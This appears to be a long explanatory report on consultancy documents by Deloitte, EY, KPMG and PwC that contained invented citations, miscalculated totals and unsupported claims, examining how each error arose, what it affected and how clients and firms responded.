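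Deloitte did much the same with a recommendation. It advised the department to adopt a long-term strategy for the software, including a modular design, in which engineers can change one part without disturbing the rest. In July it cited Carney's article in support, under the wrong title. The Financial Review's journalist pointed out that Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare, which does not support modular software. Deloitte replied that the objection was "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided", because modular software would make it easier to treat people individually. Yet the corrected recommendation drops that article and cites four other works for the modular design, all on law and automated decisions. The advice came from Deloitte's examination of the code, where engineers had added years of hasty fixes, and it would make sense without any academic citation.

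Deloitte told the department in September that the corrections "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". The department was less sure at the time, and its official Rishniw had warned that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the work, but by October it was saying publicly that the substance stood. Deloitte's assurance is right about the main finding, but the unchanged recommendations are weak evidence for it. The corrected report is based on work that Deloitte completed by 4 July, and the firm replaced the sources without repeating the analysis, so the recommendations were likely to stay the same.

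A finding can also be weak when its sources are genuine. Deloitte argued that the system's faults did not justify suspending it completely, because the detected error rate was below 0.01%. It based this on official figures of 1,326 people harmed over five years and a caseload of 640,000. But in one place Deloitte treats the 640,000 as a monthly figure and in another as a quarterly one. On the monthly reading, five years contain 60 × 640,000 = 38.4 million cases, and the error rate is

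1,326 ÷ 38,400,000 ≈ 0.0035%

On the quarterly reading, there are 20 × 640,000 = 12.8 million cases and the rate is 0.0104%, slightly above Deloitte's limit. Both calculations also make the system look better than it was. A person who stays on benefits for five years counts up to 60 times in the number of cases but only once among the people harmed. The calculations also include only detected errors, and Deloitte thought the system might contain more.

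The error rate looks much worse for the harshest penalty, cancellation of payments. Deloitte reports that the system cancelled 45 people's payments in the last three months of 2024, and separately that it cancelled 45 people's payments in the same months after an official had ordered such cancellations to stop. If these are the same 45 people, as seems likely, every cancellation in those months was a mistake. Correcting the footnotes could not have revealed this problem, and there is no sign that AI caused it.

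### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada's easternmost province, is short of nurses and doctors. Its government paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan and released the 526-page document in May 2025. The plan covers subjects such as virtual care, retention incentives and the pandemic's effects on health workers. In November, The Independent found that the plan cited research papers that do not exist.

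As in Australia, the false references named real people. Paoli reported in Fortune that one was Gail Tomblin Murphy, of the nursing school at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia. She told The Independent that the paper credited to her did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte also cited an article from the Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy, but a search of the journal's database did not find it.

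Deloitte Canada told Fortune that AI had not written the report and that staff had used it "selectively" to support a small number of research citations. This account is vaguer than Deloitte Australia's. "Support" could mean formatting a citation, or it could mean asking a chatbot to find a study that backs up a sentence already written. The second is much riskier because the chatbot may invent a study that fits the sentence.

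The plan came out three months before Rudge's discovery became public, so the Australian case could not have informed it. Deloitte had time to look for similar errors afterwards. On 27 October the Australian Department of Finance asked the firm what it had done to ensure similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to Media Dragon. The Independent published its findings the following month. Although the two Deloitte firms are legally separate, the warning to one should have prompted the other to check its own work.

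Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It has since amended the report. In August 2026, The Independent reported that a watchdog had said it could not investigate.

### Why the Canadian errors matter more

The Independent found that Deloitte had drawn on non-existent papers in its analyses of cost-effectiveness. An analysis of this kind compares the extra cost of a measure with the extra benefit it brings:

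cost per unit of benefit = extra cost ÷ extra benefit

Suppose, using invented figures, that a province offers 100 nurses C$10,000 each to stay for another year, at a total cost of C$1 million. If 20 of them would otherwise have left, the province pays C$50,000 for each nurse it keeps. If only five would have left, it pays C$200,000 for each. The province can calculate the total cost itself, but it needs research or good records of its own to learn how many nurses would have left without the payment.

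A false source therefore does more damage here than in the Australian chapter on traceability. Deloitte could drop Crawford's book and still have its test of 368 rules. But if it took a claim that some measure is good value from a nonexistent paper, it had no study to support the claim and no measured benefit to put into the calculation. Replacing the reference repairs the claim only if a real study of a similar measure reached a similar result.

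Deloitte Canada said its findings were unaffected, and that may be true of the recommendations as a whole. A province that is short of nurses has good reason to try to keep the ones it has, and a 526-page plan is unlikely to depend on a handful of papers. But a government choosing between bonuses, recruitment abroad and virtual care needs to know which gives the most for its money, and the false papers were cited on that question. To show that its conclusions about cost still hold, Deloitte would have to go beyond a general assurance and list each cost claim that had cited a false paper, with the real study that now supports it and the figure that study found.

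## Deloitte's disputed reports in Wellington and Western Australia, 2026

Deloitte finished its federal Australian report and its Canadian health plan before October 2025, when its refund to the Australian government became public, so neither can show whether the scandal changed how the firm works. Two later reports, a review of staffing at Wellington City Council and a study of merging universities in Western Australia, are a better test, and both contain serious errors. The known errors in the Wellington review are all in its data and assumptions, and the main evidence that AI wrote it is the mayor's statement. The Western Australian study has faulty references as well as calculation errors, and Deloitte disclosed in it that it had used AI.

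### When Deloitte did the work

According to News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026), the Wellington council's new chief executive, Matt Prosser, commissioned the review in August 2025, and it came out on 25 November. Christopher Rudge found the false references in the federal report that same August, and Australian officials disclosed the refund nearly seven weeks before the Wellington review came out. Deloitte had probably done much of the counting by the time of that disclosure, but it still had time to check its work.

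The dates in Western Australia are less clear. On 27 July 2025, the state's minister for tertiary education, Tony Buti, announced a committee to weigh the costs and benefits of restructuring the universities, according to the University of Western Australia's web page *WA University Sector Review*. Lucas and Guthrie (2026), in *Magic pudding. Deloitte’s three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover*, say that the state paid Deloitte for the costing in 2025. The committee's study was due by the end of that year but reportedly arrived late, according to Times Higher Education's *University merger ‘on the cards’ in Western Australia*. Deloitte may have handed in its part earlier. It most likely worked on the analysis in the second half of 2025 and finished after the refund.

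The exact date matters less because the state did not publish the analysis until October 2026. Even if Deloitte had written every reference by September 2025, it had a year to check them. It also had good reason to, because the same national firm had produced the federal report, and its chief executive had apologised in October 2025 for failures of review. Any changes Deloitte Australia made after that did not prevent the problems in this report. One bad report can't show that the firm's checking failed to improve at all, since outsiders don't know how many reports it got right.

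Deloitte disclosed its use of AI this time, which it had not done in the first version of the federal report. The firm had admitted that the earlier omission broke its own policy on telling clients about AI, so the new disclosure may only mean that staff followed that policy.

### The staffing figures in Wellington

In *Future Fit Pōneke* (Pōneke is a Māori name for Wellington), Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and, by Deloitte's estimate, save an average of NZ$33.9 million. Deloitte thought the job cuts, tighter contract management and smarter buying could together be worth up to NZ$79 million over three years.

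The headcount was wrong because Deloitte had counted current employees and vacant roles as separate people. Nobody is paid for a vacant role, so abolishing it saves nothing on the current payroll. Deloitte also relied on three-year-old employment figures. News Wire reports that these came from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower public spending, although the council was the obvious source.

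Deloitte overstated the council's staffing bill by NZ$21.5 million because it counted every employee at a full-time salary. For example, a librarian working two days a week in a job that pays NZ$80,000 full time would earn NZ$32,000, but Deloitte's method would count the full NZ$80,000. Deloitte also assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job.

Council officials set out these errors in a paper for a meeting in late August 2026, and called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed". They calculated that 284 full-time jobs would be more defensible. That is 46 (14%) fewer than Deloitte's figure, so most of the proposed cut remains after the corrections made so far. But officials warned that the new figure still does not account for other untested assumptions.

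Some of those assumptions look doubtful. Duane Leo, national secretary of the Public Service Association, a union, said Deloitte had compared Wellington with other councils without allowing for services that many of them do not provide, such as social housing and work on homelessness. He said it had also ignored the roughly 22,000 people who travel into the city to work each day. He also objected that Deloitte had assumed AI could raise productivity by up to 50% without showing that it would. The union has an interest in opposing job cuts, but a council that provides housing needs staff to do it, and correcting the headcount does not address that objection.

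People quoted the number freely in the debate over how many staff the council needed. In August 2026 the council proposed abolishing 144 roles and creating 80, a net loss of 64 jobs. Even the corrected figure of 284 is more than four times that net loss.

A Deloitte spokesperson defended the review, saying the firm was satisfied that "the report's conclusions reflect the work performed and the professional judgement applied". But conclusions that reflect the work performed can still be wrong if the work started from bad data. The spokesperson added that a human had to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions, which would mean that a human approved the double counting if that requirement was followed.

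### Did AI cause the errors in Wellington?

The mayor, Andrew Little, made his claim about AI on the radio station Newstalk ZB on 1 September 2026. He valued the review's finding that the council's systems for managing contracts were a "disaster", but called the rest "frankly, just a waste of time".

Little may be right that AI wrote large parts of the review. Deloitte replied that it uses AI tools "where appropriate", which neither confirms nor denies his claim. But the claim does little to explain the errors, because a consultant working without AI could also have counted vacant posts as people, and a language model could have written up correct figures without changing them. The rule about "project" jobs looks like the result of a keyword search, which anybody can run in a spreadsheet. A language model that had read the full job descriptions might have done better. Invented sources are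 the kind of error that most strongly suggests AI, and News Wire points out that nobody has found any in the review.

The facts of the Wellington case are reasonably secure, though some have better support than others. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported the mayor's statement, the NZ$435,000 fee and the double counting in a story that IT Brief New Zealand republished as *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). The detail about salaries comes from the council paper, which News Wire quotes, but News Wire states that AI wrote the article, which is a reason for some caution. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, gives the same figure of NZ$21.5 million.

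Cross also reported on 2 September that Deloitte had not offered a refund. The council does not seem to have asked for one. Neither Little nor Prosser had said publicly whether the council would do so, or whether it would ask Deloitte to identify the parts that AI had written.

### The university merger study

Western Australia's government was considering whether to merge the University of Western Australia (UWA) with Curtin University, Murdoch University or both. Deloitte's 219-page analysis became public in October 2026 with a remarkable result, which gave Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) its headline. Results of this kind come from a simple division:

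benefit–cost ratio = total benefits ÷ total costs

A ratio of 16 means A$16 of benefits for every A$1 of cost. Mergers are disruptive and their benefits are hard to predict, so a ratio this high depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

Critics attacked those assumptions within days. According to Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026), they complained of "flawed" assumptions and "nice round numbers", as well as reference errors "bearing the hallmarks of AI". Andrew Deeks, the vice-chancellor of Murdoch, ridiculed the study, though he was not neutral, since the state might merge his university against its will. But analyses of past mergers had also cast doubt on the benefits, as Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reported on 22 October, so there would be reason to doubt the study even if all its references were correct.

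Stanciuc says that AI generated references to sources that do not exist, but others have described the faulty references as misattributed, which suggests that real works were credited to the wrong people. The difference affects how fair Deloitte was in calling them minor errors. An invented source would do the most harm if it supported an estimate used to calculate what a merger would save or earn, as with the cost claims in the Canadian health plan.

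Critics reportedly also found an outdated university name 55 times in the study. The repeated error probably had a single source, either an old document or template or a language model trained on old text. Deloitte had disclosed using AI to proofread, but a tool that checks grammar and spelling would not normally flag a correctly spelled name that is out of date. Anyone who works at a Perth university would probably have noticed it the first time it appeared.

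### The wrong totals

Guardian Australia later found wrong sums in the study's appendix. In Stanciuc's example, two costs of merging Curtin and UWA added up to A$659 million, but Deloitte gave the total as A$399 million.

This error could have occurred without AI, through a spreadsheet formula that skips a row or a total left over from an earlier draft. Language models also get sums wrong, because they can predict the digits of an answer without working it out. A wrong total is therefore weak evidence either way about whether AI was involved. An invented reference is much better evidence of AI use, because a spreadsheet cannot produce a plausible article by a plausible author.

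The wrong total could matter more than the references if Deloitte used it in its main calculation. For any given benefits, replacing a cost of A$399 million with one of A$659 million lowers the ratio by

1 − 399 ÷ 659 ≈ 39%

A ratio of 16 would fall to about 9.7. This shows only how sensitive such a result is, because the ratio of 16 may belong to a different merger option from the one with the wrong total. A ratio of 9.7 would still favour a merger, so the assumptions about benefits probably matter more than this mistake.

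Deloitte's assurance that the modelling and findings stand may still be true. If its model adds up the separate costs itself, and somebody only copied the wrong total into the appendix, the error would not affect the result. Deloitte could settle the question by publishing the spreadsheet, so that anyone could correct the total and see whether the ratio changed, rather than having to rely on the word of the firm that made the mistake.

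### What Deloitte told the state about AI

In the study, Deloitte disclosed using AI for research, summarising and proofreading. It also reportedly told the state in writing that it had not used AI for drafting. Both statements can be true, because drafting is not among the uses it disclosed.

A ChatGPT link reportedly found in the file does not contradict either statement. It suggests that somebody used ChatGPT to find a source, which is the kind of research Deloitte had disclosed. The reported statement did not rule out all use of AI.

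Research and drafting are hard to separate. A consultant might ask ChatGPT to summarise what is known about university mergers, paste the answer into the report and change a few words. Most clients would call that drafting, though the consultant could call it summarising. If the answer included false references, they would end up in the report even though the consultant had kept the promise as they understood it.

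Deloitte publicly accepted that the study's references contained errors, which it called minor, and agreed to correct and reissue the study. It did not answer Guardian Australia's questions. It conceded more in the federal case, where it told officials that AI tools had produced the faulty citations.

### The state's demand for its money

The state hardened its position in late October. It first told Deloitte to fix the study and reissue it. After the wrong totals emerged, it sent Deloitte a letter asking for its money back sooner, according to Stanciuc. That suggests the two sides were already discussing a refund, but it does not show that Deloitte had agreed to return the whole A$166,000. A month later, Cedar News reported that the state had suspended Deloitte from government work but gave no update on the refund, so the claim appears unsettled.

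Even a full refund would be small compared with the merger, which Lucas and Guthrie describe as an A$7.6 billion proposal. They report growing political, campus and public opposition to it. The state still needs to know whether a merger is worth the cost, and the corrected study will come from the firm that got the first one wrong. The government would learn more from having an independent economist review the study, starting with its assumptions, than from corrected footnotes.

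### What disclosures, certificates and disclaimers are worth to a client

Deloitte gave Western Australia a disclosure of AI use and, reportedly, a certificate that AI had not drafted the text. It gave Wellington a disclaimer. Leo said in November 2025 that Deloitte had noted in the fine print that its assumptions needed validating and should not be relied on for decisions. The table compares these warnings and assurances with the main errors in both reports and lists the check that would have found each error.

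| Error | Disclosure that AI helped with research | Certificate that AI did not draft the text | Disclaimer that assumptions need checking | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty references (Western Australia) | Useful: suggests checking sources | No use | Little use | Open each source |
| Outdated university name (Western Australia) | Little use | No use | Little use | Ask someone at the university to read it |
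| Wrong cost totals (Western Australia) | No use | No use | Little use: a sum is not an assumption | Add up the figures |
| Vacant posts counted as people (Wellington) | No use | No use | Useful: suggests checking the data | Compare with the council's staff list |
| Part-time staff at full-time salaries (Wellington) | No use | No use | Useful: suggests checking the data | Compare with the payroll |

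A disclosure is useful when it is specific enough to tell the client where to look. Western Australia's officials knew, or could have read, that AI had helped gather the research. They did not need to check every reference to act on that. If a share f of the references is false and an official opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one reference in ten is false, opening 20 gives an 88% chance of finding a false one. At five minutes each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes. An official who found one could have sent the whole study back before the public saw it.

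But a disclosure can also draw the client's attention to the wrong part of the work. Before using AI to analyse computer code for the federal review, Deloitte gave the department a proposal that set out the tools, their risks and how it would limit those risks. The false citations came from a different use of AI, so the proposal would have given an official good reason to question the code analysis but not the footnotes.

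A certificate that no AI was used does even less to help a client find errors, because a report can be wrong however the consultants worked. It may do harm if the client then checks the report less carefully. The partner who signs it may also not know whether junior staff used a chatbot. The certificate becomes useful in a later dispute if it turns out to be false. The client can then point to a specific broken promise, which may help more than a general complaint about quality, depending on the contract.

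Clients would do better to ask for a different certificate, in which a named person confirms that they opened every cited source and found that it supports the sentence citing it. This would cover false references from any cause, including a consultant copying them from someone else's list, and would be hard to sign honestly without doing the work. To check the calculations, clients could ask for the spreadsheet.

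Deloitte's Wellington disclaimer was the most relevant of the three to the errors that occurred. This is awkward for the council, which had its own staff list and payroll and was better placed than Deloitte to notice that the report counted vacant posts as staff and part-time librarians as full-time. Prosser had promised in November 2025 to "critically assess everything in the report", but the council paper listing the salary error came nine months later.

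That does not excuse Deloitte. The whole review started from the size of the council's workforce, and Deloitte could have asked the council for that figure. A consultant can reasonably be cautious in an early estimate and ask a client to confirm details that only the client knows, but the council paid NZ$435,000 for advice on how many people it should employ. It is hard to see what use that advice was if the council could not rely on it to make decisions.

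## EY Canada's report and the spread of its false sources

EY Canada released its report *Points of Attack* for free to promote its cybersecurity business. Whether its false sources did any harm depends on who believed and repeated the report, which is harder to establish than the size of a refund.

### What EY published and withdrew

Loyalty programmes reward customers with points or air miles that they can exchange for flights, goods or vouchers. Criminals steal these points, often by logging in with passwords leaked from other websites. EY's 44-page *Points of Attack* (2025) describes these thefts and recommends defences. Its cover date is 14 July 2025, although GPTZero says EY published it late that year. GPTZero describes the three credited employees as two partners and a senior manager, and EY lists the third as its national cybersecurity leader in Canada.

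GPTZero published its findings on 14 May 2026, and EY took the report down. According to BIIA, a trade association that reposted the Financial Times' story, EY said it was "reviewing the circumstances that led to this article's publication". It added that it took the accuracy of all its publications seriously and was committed to using AI responsibly. EY did not say in its statement whether AI had written any of the report.

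### How many references were false

EY's report has no footnotes, but it names some sources in the text and lists 27 in a table at the end. GPTZero judged 16 of the 27 (59%) to be hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca and Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, which quotes GPTZero's email to the press. GPTZero's online article explains its judgment on eight of these, with stronger evidence for some than for others. The research firm Gartner has no publication with the title EY gave. But for an article credited to the news site BleepingComputer, GPTZero found only a dead link and accepted that the site might have removed the page.

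Some coverage gave higher figures. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* put the share of citations that were "fabricated, broken or incorrectly referenced" at more than 70%, or at least 19 of the 27. This may be a wider category, since it would include a real article with a broken link. The figure may also be a mix-up with GPTZero's separate estimate that AI had written 72% of the report's text. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* gave the count of 16 but also referred to "dozens" of untraceable references, which would mean at least 24.

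The text also contained other errors, several of which a reader could have found by comparing pages 6 and 11. On page 6, EY says loyalty fraud has risen by 89% since 2019, but on page 11 it says the same increase took place between 2018 and 2019. EY attributes the claim that 72% of programmes have suffered fraud or theft to one company on page 6 and to another on page 11. GPTZero traced that figure to a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. On page 6, EY says fraudsters redeemed US$3.1 billion of points in the United States, but on page 11 it gives the figure as about US$1 billion a year. EY did not mention this difference, though two organisations can reasonably produce different estimates.

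Readers cannot check the longer case studies because EY does not name the companies. One describes a European airline that lost 23 million miles to thieves, and another describes a grocery chain whose employee sold points for cash.

### Two meanings of US$200 billion

In its summary, EY says that the world's loyalty points are worth more than US$200 billion and that 30–50% of them go unused. That would make the unused points worth US$60–100 billion. On page 10, however, US$200 billion is the value of unredeemed points alone. If those are 30–50% of all points, the total must be between

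200 ÷ 0.5 = US$400 billion and 200 ÷ 0.3 ≈ US$667 billion

which is at least twice the figure in the summary. GPTZero matched each version to a false entry in EY's table. A Forbes article called "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy" supported the first, and a 2022 McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report" supported the second. Neither exists, though GPTZero found a real Forbes article from 2020 that used the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy".

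On a more charitable reading, both pages could refer to the same US$200 billion of outstanding points, 30–50% of which customers will never use. All outstanding points are unredeemed, since a point disappears when a customer redeems it. *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, EY's web page promoting the report, describes the figures in almost that way. But according to page 10, the stock of idle value results from the 30–50% of points that customers never redeem, which fits GPTZero's reading better. Readers cannot settle the question by checking the sources, because there are none to open.

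EY probably ended up with two versions of the US$200 billion figure because somebody joined two lists, perhaps from two drafts or two chatbot answers. The last five entries in the table, including McKinsey's, give a year in brackets after the publisher's name, but the 22 before them, including the Forbes one, do not.

The figure for unredeemed points may be roughly right. Loyalty360's *Loyalty Fraud Continues to Rise Alongside Increasing Point Values* quotes an estimate of US$238 billion from the research firm RFi Group. In PYMNTS's *The Rising Tide Of Loyalty Fraud*, Peter Maeder, co-founder of an association that fights loyalty fraud, values the rewards in customers' accounts worldwide at US$250 billion. EY could have cited either estimate but did not, so readers could not tell whether its figure was plausible or invented.

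### From a blog post to EY's table

The false McKinsey report had been cited online before EY cited it. *Points to Value* (Salazar Genovez, 2025), posted on the website Financial IT on 26 May 2025, listed it as a source. The post is by Ruben Salazar Genovez, who runs Gennius XYZ, a company that turns loyalty points into tradable digital tokens. GPTZero says the post appeared six months before EY's report, but it appeared only seven weeks before the date on the report's cover.

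The post says that the McKinsey report "estimates $200B in unredeemed rewards globally". EY's table uses the same words, with "billion" written out, and links only to McKinsey's home page. The shared wording is better evidence of copying than the shared title, because anyone might invent that title for a report on loyalty schemes. But it doesn't show that EY's staff read the post. An AI search tool could have found it for them, or the same chatbot could have given the false reference to both EY and the post's author.

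By then, the figure's meaning had already changed. Two months earlier, Salazar Genovez (2025) wrote in *From Miles To Digital Assets* that companies issued more than US$200 billion of points a year and that customers left about US$50 billion unredeemed. In May he described the whole US$200 billion as idle, four times as much. The larger figure better promotes a company that puts idle points to use, though he may simply have confused the two. Chain's *The Tokenized Future of Rewards* (2025) repeated the earlier version in August.

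| Date | Author | What the US$200 billion measures | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Salazar Genovez | Points issued each year | Deloitte and Bond Brand Loyalty |
| 26 May 2025 | Salazar Genovez | Points left idle each year | Non-existent McKinsey report |
| 14 July 2025 | EY, page 4 | All loyalty points | Non-existent Forbes article |
| 14 July 2025 | EY, page 10 | Unredeemed points | Non-existent McKinsey report |
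| 27 August 2025 | Chain | Points issued each year | "Estimated", by nobody in particular |

Journalists can garble a number as well. When Consulting.ca reported on the false McKinsey reference, it gave the sum as US$200 million.

### Newspapers and chatbots

According to GPTZero, the only source for this, a Canberra Times article referred to EY's report and ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. GPTZero does not say which of EY's claims the article used, so the article shows that EY's report reached Australian readers, but not that the McKinsey figure did. Only the Canberra Times decided to trust EY, and the other newspapers republished its article.

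GPTZero asked three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, "What is the average time to detect loyalty fraud?" and published screenshots of their answers. All three cited EY's report, which contains many invented references. The report's summary puts the average at 150 to 180 days and gives no source. GPTZero calls what the chatbots repeated hallucinations, but it has not shown that this figure is false.

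The three bad answers do not show how often this happens. GPTZero's question nearly repeats a sentence in EY's report, "The average time to detect loyalty fraud ranges from 150 to 180 days", so searching for that question would be unusually likely to find the report. GPTZero also does not say how many other questions it tried.

The method used in a Columbia University study would also work for measuring how often chatbots rely on EY Canada's report. As Fortune (2025) reported, the researchers asked chatbots to identify news articles, including the publisher, date and web address, and counted the mistakes. Perplexity got 37% of the queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Those figures are too old to describe current chatbots, and they measure a different kind of error. To test reliance on EY's report, someone could write 100 questions that a retailer's fraud team might ask, without looking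 at EY's wording, and count the answers that rely on the report. Asking the same questions again after EY's withdrawal would show how much the withdrawal had changed that number.

The press coverage of the KPMG and PwC reports in the summer of 2026 is poor evidence of spread, because it warned readers about the errors. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of …* (Hale, 2026) and TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* both put the problem in the headline. The KPMG case does show another way a free report can do harm. Several organisations denied what the firm wrote about their use of AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said …* (Constantin, 2026).

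### Who could have lost by relying on EY

On the last page of the report, EY told readers not to rely on the material as professional advice. But it called the document an "advisory report" and addressed it to heads of security, fraud teams, threat analysts and loyalty programme managers. These people decide what a company spends on preventing fraud, and EY's consultants were using the report to win their business.

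No company is known to have lost money by following the report. GPTZero itself thinks it had little impact in Canada, though it may have circulated privately in client briefings. Much of the advice was also sensible regardless of what the points are worth. For example, EY recommended asking customers for a second proof of identity at login and watching for employees who alter balances, and a retailer would probably benefit from doing both.

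The US$200 billion figure is probably one of the less harmful errors, because a retailer knows how many points it has issued and doesn't need a world total. It is more likely to use an estimate of fraud losses. EY gives two for the United States, US$1 billion on page 11 and US$3.1 billion on page 6. Maeder puts the rewards held in American accounts at US$60 billion, so these figures would mean annual losses of about 1.7% or 5.2%. A retailer with US$10 million of outstanding points would expect to lose roughly US$167,000 a year at the lower rate and US$517,000 at the higher. A system that stopped the fraud for US$300,000 a year would be worth buying only at the higher rate.

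The higher figure also looks doubtful, because it covers only the United States yet exceeds Thomson Reuters' range of US$1–3 billion for annual losses worldwide. A careful retailer would use its own records instead. But EY argued that many companies monitor loyalty fraud badly, and those companies would have had the most reason to use EY's numbers.

### What a withdrawal can undo

By removing the report, EY stopped offering it to new readers and withdrew its name from the claims. Chatbots that search the web should also find it less often. But EY could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A second file of the report survives in a copy from January 2026 and gives both versions of the US$200 billion figure. The withdrawal did not correct the Australian newspapers, and EY has no control over the Financial IT post that first cited the McKinsey report.

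Taking a report down without an explanation can make its errors harder to spot. Someone who follows a newspaper's or chatbot's reference to EY finds a missing page and can't tell whether the figure was wrong or the firm had reorganised its website. A notice at the old address listing the false sources and the claims that depended on them would have made the reason clear.

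## KPMG and PwC: errors of referencing or invented facts

KPMG withdrew its faulty report, as EY had done a month earlier. PwC Middle East instead chose to correct its four reports and said it was updating some of their citations, which can fix bad references but not false statements.

The KPMG and PwC reports contain both referencing errors and invented facts, sometimes in the same sentence. Correcting the references would have fully fixed about a third of the KPMG claims that GPTZero could check. PwC's boldest claims had footnotes that led to real web pages, so the footnotes needed little correction.

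### What "5 of 45" means

KPMG International's *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* presents the firm's annual study of customer experience. All 45 of the report's references belong to case studies in one chapter, which describes how companies in different countries use AI to serve customers. GPTZero searched for the source of each reference and judged only five to be accurate.

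Not all of the remaining 40 failures were invented sources. GPTZero labelled 16 references "Hallucination", 12 "Unsure" and 12 "Unable to determine". For most of the 16, it still found a real page that KPMG seemed to mean. For example, KPMG cited a 2025 article from the carmaker Škoda as "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT", but the real title is "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities". GPTZero called the reference a hallucination because the title and date were wrong, but a reader who searched online for KPMG's title would probably find the article.

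The 12 references that GPTZero could not resolve are less useful to readers. One reads, in full, "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." It names a Czech online shop and a topic but no specific page. KPMG may have meant a real page each time, but only KPMG could identify it.

GPTZero applied its labels somewhat inconsistently. It called the reference for Philips, the Dutch health technology company, a hallucination because the title and author were wrong, but it was only "unsure" about a reference for the NHS in Greater Manchester with the same two faults. According to GPTZero's own notes, three of the five references that it said "exist" also have a wrong author or year. A stricter judge would accept two of the 45 references, while one who asked only whether a reader could identify a likely source would accept 33.

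### Accurate references, unsupported claims

GPTZero next compared KPMG's claims with the sources for those 33 references. It judged that 12 supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. It did not test every statement in each case study, and consulting firms often use a footnote for only part of a paragraph, so it may have judged a few of the 14 too harshly. The table combines GPTZero's judgments of the references and the claims.

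| GPTZero's label for the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 14 | 33 |

Only one of the five KPMG claims with accurate references was fully supported, compared with six of the 16 whose references GPTZero called hallucinations. If bad formatting were the real problem, the claims with accurate references should have been the best supported. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they give no reason to think that an accurate reference meant a KPMG claim was reliable.

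References 32 to 40 support the same conclusion. KPMG formatted these differently, with quotation marks around the titles, and they include four of the five accurate references. GPTZero suspects that a better tool produced them or that a person edited them. It could match five of the nine to a source, but only one of those sources fully supported KPMG's claim. An editor who corrected the titles without reading the articles would get this result.

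For 11 of the 14 unsupported claims, GPTZero objects that the source does not describe AI agents, the technology KPMG's report was about. One of these claims concerns KPN, a Dutch telecoms company. KPMG cited a Microsoft article that mentions agents at KPN, but GPTZero points out that these agents are people.

KPMG's titles are skewed in the same way. In at least five references, KPMG's title includes "AI" but the title of the page that GPTZero matched to it does not. For instance, "Sun Life Philippines Goes Live with ALLFINANZ SPARK" became "AI Underwriting Transformation Using ALLFINANZ SPARK SaaS". Misquoting titles this way misleads readers who only glance at the reference list into thinking that the source supports the claim.

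### Verbund, JR East and Emirates

On page 29, KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund used AI agents for real-time analysis as part of an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem". The closest source GPTZero could find was a 2025 press release about Verbund's venture capital unit, Verbund X, investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that is developing an AI platform to manage energy across a grid.

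KPMG's version has three mistakes. It credits Verbund with a product that belongs to Qurrent. It describes a service for households, with smart appliances and car charging, although Qurrent works for commercial and industrial customers. It also adds the AI agents, which do not appear in the press release. A correct footnote would have made these mistakes easier to spot, because the real title, "VERBUND X Ventures invests in AI start-up Qurrent for energy solutions", shows that the AI company is Qurrent, not Verbund.

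KPMG also wrote that the East Japan Railway Company (JR East) used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. KPMG cited a 2019 work called "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", which GPTZero traced to a press release titled "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance". The alliance promotes apps for planning and paying for travel. The release does not mention AI, and JR East issued it about five years before companies could buy AI agents.

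GPTZero concludes that KPMG's claims about the railway are "probably fabricated". They are certainly unsupported, but a press release from 2019 cannot establish what JR East was doing in 2025. The railway might have adopted AI agents since then, in which case KPMG was right by accident and a newer source could confirm it. The claim about Verbund could be true only if Verbund runs a second, similar service of its own.

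KPMG made a plainer error about Emirates when it wrote, on page 42, that the airline had a mobile chatbot named Sara that could talk to passengers and change their flights. Sara is actually a robot assistant, introduced in 2023, that can converse to some extent but cannot change bookings. All 45 of the report's references are in another chapter, so correcting them would not have fixed this error.

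Some of the partly supported claims were out of date. KPMG described the Assistant app, which the French railway SNCF had replaced in about 2022. KPMG's numbers for the medical booking service Doctolib also seem to date from 2022. These errors could have come from an old slide deck as easily as from a language model trained on old text.

One figure does not fit the pattern of exaggeration. On page 7, KPMG cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. Its *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, gave 71% for what looks like the same question, up from 64% a year earlier. GPTZero allows that there may be an innocent explanation, such as a different survey. If there is none, KPMG understated the enthusiasm for AI that it was trying to demonstrate. The reference is too vague for anyone outside the firm to identify the source.

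### The organisations that objected

GPTZero could only compare KPMG's claims with published sources, but the organisations in the case studies knew what software they used. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. By 13 June 2026, a day after the exposure, KPMG had removed the report and was investigating.

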